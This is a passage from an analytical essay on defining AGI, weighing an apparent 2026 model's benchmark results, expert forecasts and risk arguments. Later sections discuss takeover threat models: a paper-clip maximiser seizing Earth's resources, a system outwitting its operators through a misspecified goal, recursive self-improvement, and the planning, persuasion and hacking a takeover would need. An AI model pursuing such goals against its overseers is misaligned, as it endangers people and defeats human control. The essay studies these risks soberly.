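If "human-level" means the level of one person, this argument is hard to resist. Two philosophers objected to it in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story observed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as "an anthropocentric bias". They could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that need no physical action, as Morris and colleagues do. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table of replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent. In his view, people infer intelligence from behaviour partly because they know that a human produced it, and this knowledge is evidence rather than bias. His objection would apply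 to every definition in the table, since all of them judge a system by what it can do, but it gives no reason to think that Astra does less than its scores indicate.

### Most economically valuable work

On present evidence, Astra fails the test for AGI in OpenAI's charter. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports about 21 per cent for Astra and 41.3 per cent for its own Claude Fable 5.2.

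Both scores are below half, even though the index requires only work as good as a professional's, a lower bar than the charter's "outperform". The index also covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely, so it can't show how a system would do across the whole economy. But hardly any individual would score well on it, because an accountant, for example, usually can't animate a film. A system can therefore fail the charter's test and still be more general than any one person. Scores have also risen so fast that some model may soon pass half of the projects. If so, people will argue about what counts as "economically valuable work" and whether freelance projects represent it.

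OpenAI has a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with what tools. Nobody can apply this definition to Astra without first answering these questions. Sam Altman had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, though he also thought it was "close, at least".

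### Task lists and ability scores

Astra's many test scores do not show where it falls on Google DeepMind's levels, because they are shares of test items, while the levels are based on percentiles of skilled adults. The AGI Society lists 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Without an agreed set of tasks, nobody can say whether Astra's strong results outweigh its weak ones.

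In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several kinds of definition to one body of evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human mental abilities or on learning new skills, and the economic definition required evidence about the replacement of workers. Aguilera Briones concludes that Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, and the ARC-AGI tests offer "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so another scorer might reach different verdicts, but it is clear from the definitions themselves that they measure different things.

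Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these skills into ten abilities drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, memory, vision and speed. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both received zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. A model that scored zero on this ability and full marks on the rest would total 90 and not count as AGI, even if it far surpassed people in mathematics.

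In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no score for Astra appears to have followed. Astra's score would depend partly on what the testers accept as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that as long as a system learns from its user and adapts, it is a detail whether it stores memories in its weights or writes them on a scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of tasks that a system can solve through "compensatory strategies", and testers who share their caution might not give full marks to a system that remembers by keeping good notes.

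Marcus and Brundage require success on at least eight of their ten tasks, which they would treat as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces a September 2026 remark by Marcus that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. He is a party to the bet, so this is not an independent ruling. The tasks are also a poor measure of the human level. Three require Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries, so a system cannot pass eight without achieving at least one of these, and almost every human would fail. Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and notes that Marcus had helped write the more modest definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

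### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman drew attention to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

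The difference comes from the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions. Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 per cent with the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But people don't have to play from written notes after forgetting their own reasoning, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with humans.

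ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore counts the actions a player needs as well as the games it completes. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. Even so, it does not claim that Astra is AGI, and warned at the test's launch that a full score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in which people learn.

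By late November several models were at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2. That month Epoch AI, a research group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

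These results bear out ARC Prize's warning and support Mitchell's point that a job is more than a series of tasks. They don't show that the models are less capable than an ordinary person, since most people would also fail to meet a research group's standard for its staff.

### Creativity and efficient learning

Two pioneers of AGI research gave Musser other reasons for denying that AGI had arrived. Goertzel had used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. If AGI is defined by comparison with one capable human, this comes close to conceding that Astra is AGI. He objected that Astra lacks a creative spark. The AGI Society describes a possible counterexample, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of a famous open problem in mathematics. But a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified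 it, so their combined work does not establish that either system is general.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objected that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet and vast computing power. He argued that it would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. Astra fails this standard, but so do people, so it describes something beyond the human level. A more moderate complaint is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a single year. This reply works if intelligence means what a system can do now, but not if it means how efficiently a system acquires new abilities, as ARC Prize holds. Even then, the result depends on the measure of efficiency. Astra needed fewer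 moves than people to master the games, but its 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize puts the electricity for a human brain at well under a cent per game.

### The Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Its agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, limited Microsoft's rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. The agreement reportedly came to define AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. That definition is clear enough to enforce, but it measures commercial success, which depends on prices and competitors as well as the system's abilities. Under revised terms in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have had to verify any declaration of AGI, and some payments and research rights depended on its verdict.

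The companies have since changed the terms again. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. In September, Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that he thought AGI was finally out of the agreement, and Brockman did not correct him. If the interviewer was right, Brockman's statement that AGI had arrived had no effect under the contract.

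### Facts and words

Some of the disagreement about Astra is factual. Further tests could show how it scores on the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, whether it retains what it learns for months, and how much paid work it can do without help. Anyone who called Astra AGI because it could do most jobs would have to withdraw the claim if it kept failing most of the projects.

Testing could not settle other parts of the dispute. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could accept all of Astra's scores and still disagree, because Agüera y Arcas asks whether a system has an open-ended range of abilities and Bach asks how much it had to consume to acquire them. Whether to compare Astra with one adult or with a specialist in every trade also depends on what the term is taken to mean. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores involve both testing and definition, because testers can measure what Astra does with each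 harness but still have to decide whether the software that preserves its reasoning is part of the system they are judging.

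## Whether forecasts and risk warnings need a definition of AGI

Mitchell quotes forecasts such as "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028". Nobody can check that forecast without choosing a definition of AGI, since Astra already meets some definitions and fails others. Warnings that AGI threatens humanity seem open to the same objection. Forecasters and safety researchers can often avoid this objection by naming a more specific event, though this doesn't make their predictions agree.

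### Two questions and a gap of 69 years

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. As *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports, they asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything. One question, answered by 1,714 respondents, was about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, answered by 774, was about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace, Stewart and colleagues fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. The averages gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116.

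The gap is odd because both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the difference, which also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They point out that only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. Others may have believed, like Mitchell, that a job is more than its tasks.

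Neither question used the term AGI, and both defined the event they asked about, but the forecasts still disagreed. Answers also varied under a single definition, depending on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. Vagueness in the term cannot explain that difference, because both groups were asked about the same event.

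AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range that covers both questions, with a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary than a single date. But if the two groups had different events in mind, the range mixes uncertainty about the date with uncertainty about which event is being forecast.

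### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the American research organisation RAND in April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues trace much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive to differences in what people are predicting. Some forecast when a system will first exist in a laboratory, others when people will use it widely, and others when it will change the economy. These events can be far apart. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

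On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, so its 2033 date can't be compared directly with the survey's 2047. Sarma and colleagues themselves mix up definitions in places. They describe full automation of labour as requiring deployment, although the survey asked only about feasibility. In one passage they also define the survey's "high-level machine intelligence" in an older, weaker sense, as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person.

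Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They cite a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter at 30 per cent. The list of problems is public and the event is about as well defined as any in AI forecasting, so these experts disagreed about the future of AI.

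### Forecasting a milestone instead

A forecaster who names a measurable milestone can find out whether the forecast was right. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He could also work out why he was wrong. He had not known whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the fast trend and the slower one before it. He also overlooked that, when scores double at a steady pace, going from 10 to 20 per cent takes no longer than going from 2 to 4 per cent. Nobody can check his March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030 in this way unless he and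 his critics first agree on a definition of AGI.

Forecasts about unsolved mathematics seem to have missed by even more. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Mitchell distrusts forecasts because intuitions about intelligence have so often failed. These forecasts seem to have been wrong too, but because they underestimated progress.

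A precise milestone can also be too narrow to show what people want to know. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the others solved none. High scores on FrontierMath therefore did not show that a model could routinely do original research. The 3 per cent is an equally poor guide to AI as a whole, because AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

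Some forecasters choose broader milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028, down from late 2029 three months earlier. This milestone is closer to what governments and workers care about than a benchmark score is, and it needs no list of tasks. But no company is likely to face exactly that choice, so observers will have to infer what a company would do.

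Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defended the vaguer term in June 2026 by comparing AGI to the Bay Area. To someone setting out from Los Angeles, the Bay Area is a clear destination, but it becomes vague on arrival, when the traveller has to decide which part to go to. In the same way, the growing ambiguity of "AGI" as systems approach it does not show that the idea was always empty. This is a good answer to anyone who takes the quarrels over Astra as proof of incoherence, but it works only if the parts of the destination are close together compared with the length of the journey. If the survey's two questions did describe different events, the nearer was 24 years away in 2023 and the other was 69 years beyond it, so the gap between them was nearly three times the distance to the first.

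### Paper clips and human intentions

Mitchell's objections to risk warnings are mostly about the view of intelligence behind them. She retells the thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a superintelligent system given the goal of making paper clips turns everything on Earth into them. She also cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's example of a system that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus that decimates humanity, because its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm.

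She replies that people do not organise their lives around one fixed goal. Their goals grow out of innate needs and the society around them. Greater intelligence also gives people more insight into others' intentions and the effects of their own actions, which lets them act differently.

This is a strong objection to any story in which a brilliant machine misreads its instructions, since a system able to seize the Earth's resources would surely know that nobody wanted it to. But Bostrom had anticipated this in his book, where he argues that even a system that understood exactly what its makers meant would pursue the goal they actually gave it. A fraudster can understand his victims' wishes without sharing them. People who see that an action would hurt someone change course because they care about that person or fear the consequences, and Mitchell gives no reason to expect either motive in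 a machine.

Mitchell's observation about human goals is also weak evidence about AI, because she says that developers train current systems to optimise a reward. If human goals form differently, that is a reason to expect AI goals to be unlike ours. Still, Bostrom's general claim is only that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal, which does not show that developers are likely to build a dangerous combination. That depends on what goals training produces, and researchers can study this without deciding what counts as AGI.

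Mitchell also quotes Katja Grace, the lead author of the survey. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace wrote that for almost any human goal, taking over the universe as a step towards it is "entirely laughable", and asked why AI goals should be different. She immediately gave the usual answer, that a takeover might be far easier for an AI system than for a person, and treated how much easier as an open empirical question. She found many gaps in the argument for existential risk and did not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. But she concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, which is not clear from Mitchell's quotation.

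Many of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues later surveyed took a similar view. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so the worried group was not small under any wording. These are opinions, and the respondents have a poor record of predicting dates.

### Can AI improve AI?

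Mitchell is also sceptical of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI, including itself, and each gain helps produce the next. She quotes a prediction of machines "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are". She argues that if intelligence is a complex system that extends beyond a single brain, a machine's intelligence will probably not have "seamless access" to its own software, just as people cannot easily re-engineer their brains. People have instead become more intelligent collectively, with the help of computers, schools and libraries.

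The comparison with the brain is doubtful because engineers can copy an AI model, change it, test the result and discard it if it is worse, which nobody can do with a brain. An AI system that works as a researcher could use the same methods on its successor without special insight into its own thinking. It could also use the collective route that Mitchell describes, since it can build tools and share results.

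AI systems were already speeding up AI research by late 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would prefer automated researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. METR's estimate is rough and covers only one company. It counts against Mitchell's doubt that AI could readily help to improve AI, but it is not evidence for gains of a thousand or a million times.

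Whether gains of that size are possible depends on the kind of growth the feedback produces. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, distinguishes exponential growth from faster hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate kx, and every doubling takes the same time. If AI also speeds up the research that improves AI, growth might be hyperbolic, with a rate of kx², and each doubling would take half as long as the last. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

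No physical process can do that. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to flatten the curve into an S shape eventually, but they say that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when the frictions will take hold. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median respondent gave an even chance to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence was only 10 per cent.

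### Stating a risk without the word

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of performance to replace a single threshold for AGI. They also describe levels of autonomy, which depend on how much of a task people hand over to a system, and give examples of the risks each of these levels brings.

| Autonomy | Example | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Sketching with pencil and paper | None from AI |
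| 1. Tool | Correcting a text with a grammar checker | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2. Consultant | Asking a language model to summarise documents | Excessive trust, radicalisation, manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Training with a chess program | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | Using AI to drive a scientific discovery | Mass job losses, loss of human purpose |
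| 5. Agent | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Goals that people did not intend, concentration of power |

Better performance makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to grant. They may use a very capable system only as a tool, or give too much freedom to a mediocre one. Morris and colleagues associate job losses with the Expert level of performance and many existential risks with the two levels above it, where a system might outwit its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. The scheme makes warnings more specific because they have to include both what a system can do and what people let it do. The performance levels still depend on what counts as "most" cognitive tasks.

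Company safety policies avoid the problem of defining AGI by naming particular abilities. Sarma and colleagues explain that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind require stronger safeguards when a model reaches specified dangerous capabilities, whether or not it is generally intelligent. Anthropic's policy, for instance, has a threshold for AI that can do AI research on its own. The policies focus on capabilities because a system could be dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity or biology before it met any definition of AGI. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Such flaws let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. An attacker could use the same skill to break in, even if the system did not count as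 AGI.

Applying capability thresholds also takes judgement. One threshold in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy is whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and testers could disagree about "significantly". But they can narrow the disagreement by comparing how far people get on related, harmless tasks with and without the model. No comparable experiment would show whether a model is AGI.

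### What a vague term costs a risk argument

A vague term causes the most trouble when an argument combines a date based on one definition with a risk estimate based on another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033, meaning a system that passes a fixed set of tests. A safety researcher gives a 20 per cent chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe, meaning a superintelligence that acts on its own. Multiplying the two gives 10 per cent, but this is not the probability of anything either of them described. The argument also needs an estimate of how likely the system that passes the tests is to lead to the superintelligence, and how soon. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could be AGI by an economic definition without pursuing goals independently in the way that worries safety researchers.

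Plans that begin "when AGI arrives" have a related problem, because officials may not agree that it has arrived. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Not every warning can be reduced to a single ability. To take control of the Earth's resources, Bostrom's paper-clip maker would have to plan, persuade people, break into computers and run factories, and testing each skill separately might not show what a system could do by combining them. Generality therefore matters to this argument. Anyone who makes it can still list the abilities a takeover would require and say how good a system would have to be at each, which gives critics something to test.

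A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software threatens the grid however AGI is defined. Genewein and colleagues doubt that the arrival of human-level AGI would be a single transformative step, and think a series of large changes may be more likely. If they are right, governments could not use even a perfect definition of AGI to decide when to start taking precautions.
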